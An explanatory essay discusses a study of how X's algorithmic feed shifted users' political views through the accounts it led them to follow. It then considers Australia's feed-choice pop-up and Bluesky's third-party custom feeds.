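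Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues measured the effects of turning X's algorithmic ranking on and off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. They could measure the two effects separately because some participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the study and others the chronological one.

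Turning the algorithm on made people more active on X and made some of their political views more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. They did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans, and affective polarisation didn't change measurably.

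Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. If ranking influenced people only through what they saw that week, turning it on and turning it off should have had roughly opposite effects.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to which accounts people follow. They found that the algorithm showed more conservative posts, and fewer posts from traditional news organisations, than the chronological feed did. People who saw its recommendations began to follow conservative activists. When other participants turned the algorithm off, they kept following the activists they already followed and still saw those activists' posts in the chronological feed.

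The reward for frequent posting can make this worse. For example, a user might follow 50 accounts that each post once a day, then follow ten activists the algorithm recommends, who each post ten times a day. When the user switches to the chronological feed, the activists, who make up a sixth of the followed accounts, supply 100 of the 150 daily posts.

This explanation fits the evidence well, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers randomised the feed people used during the study, not the one they had chosen beforehand. People who had already left X's default may have been more open to persuasion by the algorithm, or may have had more left to learn from it, than people who had never changed the setting. Researchers could test the explanation directly by turning off the algorithm for everyone in a new sample and, for a random half, also removing the accounts they had followed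 on its recommendation. If the explanation is right, only that half should change their views.

The results from X agree with those from Meta more than the headlines suggest. Guess and colleagues only turned ranking off, and doing that had little effect on attitudes on X too. Neither result shows that ranking has no political effect. The X results also don't show that ranking pushes people to the right everywhere, since they cover one company at one time, under Elon Musk, and X has since replaced the ranking system studied.

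The finding suggests that Australia's pop-up will help new users more than existing ones. Someone who chooses the following feed on their first day on X will build a list of accounts without the algorithm's help, while someone who has used the ranked feed for five years will switch to a list of accounts that the algorithm helped them choose. To make the choice more meaningful, a small addition to the rules could have platforms offer existing users a second screen that shows which accounts they began to follow after a recommendation and lets them drop any they no longer want.

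The government could also test whether the law works by having platforms send the notification to a random half of users a few months before the rest. Researchers could then compare the two groups' time on the app, the sources they saw and their political views. The September draft included a scheme to give approved researchers access to platforms' data, which would make this comparison much easier.

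### Feeds made by other people on Bluesky

An off switch lets users choose between two ranking objectives, both designed by the platform. The social network Bluesky, by contrast, has let anyone build a feed since 2023. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky requests posts from the feed maker's server. The server returns an ordered list, using whatever rule the maker likes, and Bluesky fetches and displays the posts. Users can pin several feeds and switch between them while keeping the same account and followers.

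ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, suggests this could let a news organisation run a feed that favours verified reporting, a university promote research, and a community collect posts on a shared interest. For the cyclist with five posts waiting, one feed could rank them by truth, another by significance and a third by novelty. The cyclist could switch between feeds, reading the council's notices in the morning and looking at new beetles at night.

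People have been keener to make custom feeds on Bluesky than to use them. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf et al., 2024) counted roughly 40,000 custom feeds when the network had a little over five million accounts, or about one feed for every 130 accounts. *Bluesky: Network topology, polarization, and algorithmic curation* (Quelle and Bovet, 2025) analysed the network up to May 2024 and concluded that uptake of the feeds appeared to be limited.

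These figures may understate current use, because Bluesky has grown a great deal since then and likes and public records miss some people who only read a feed. They still match the low use of ranking controls on larger platforms. Bluesky's early users were also unusually interested in how social networks work, so if most of them didn't use custom feeds, a typical Instagram user seems unlikely to look for one.

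A market in feeds has other weaknesses. Somebody has to pay for the servers, and the maker of a popular feed could start selling places in it. A feed labelled "verified news" may also involve very little verification. Most users can't inspect a feed's ranking rule, so they would have to trust its maker's reputation, as they now trust the platform's.

Even so, a few good feeds could help many people if someone else showed them to users. The Australian pop-up could offer, as a third choice beside recommendations and followed accounts, a short list of feeds run by organisations such as public broadcasters or libraries, with one sentence on what each feed puts first. Platforms would have to open their systems to outsiders, which Meta and TikTok would resist more than an off switch, and the government would have to stay out of choosing the organisations. A trial with a small random group of users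 would show whether people who never search for a custom feed will pick one when an app asks them.
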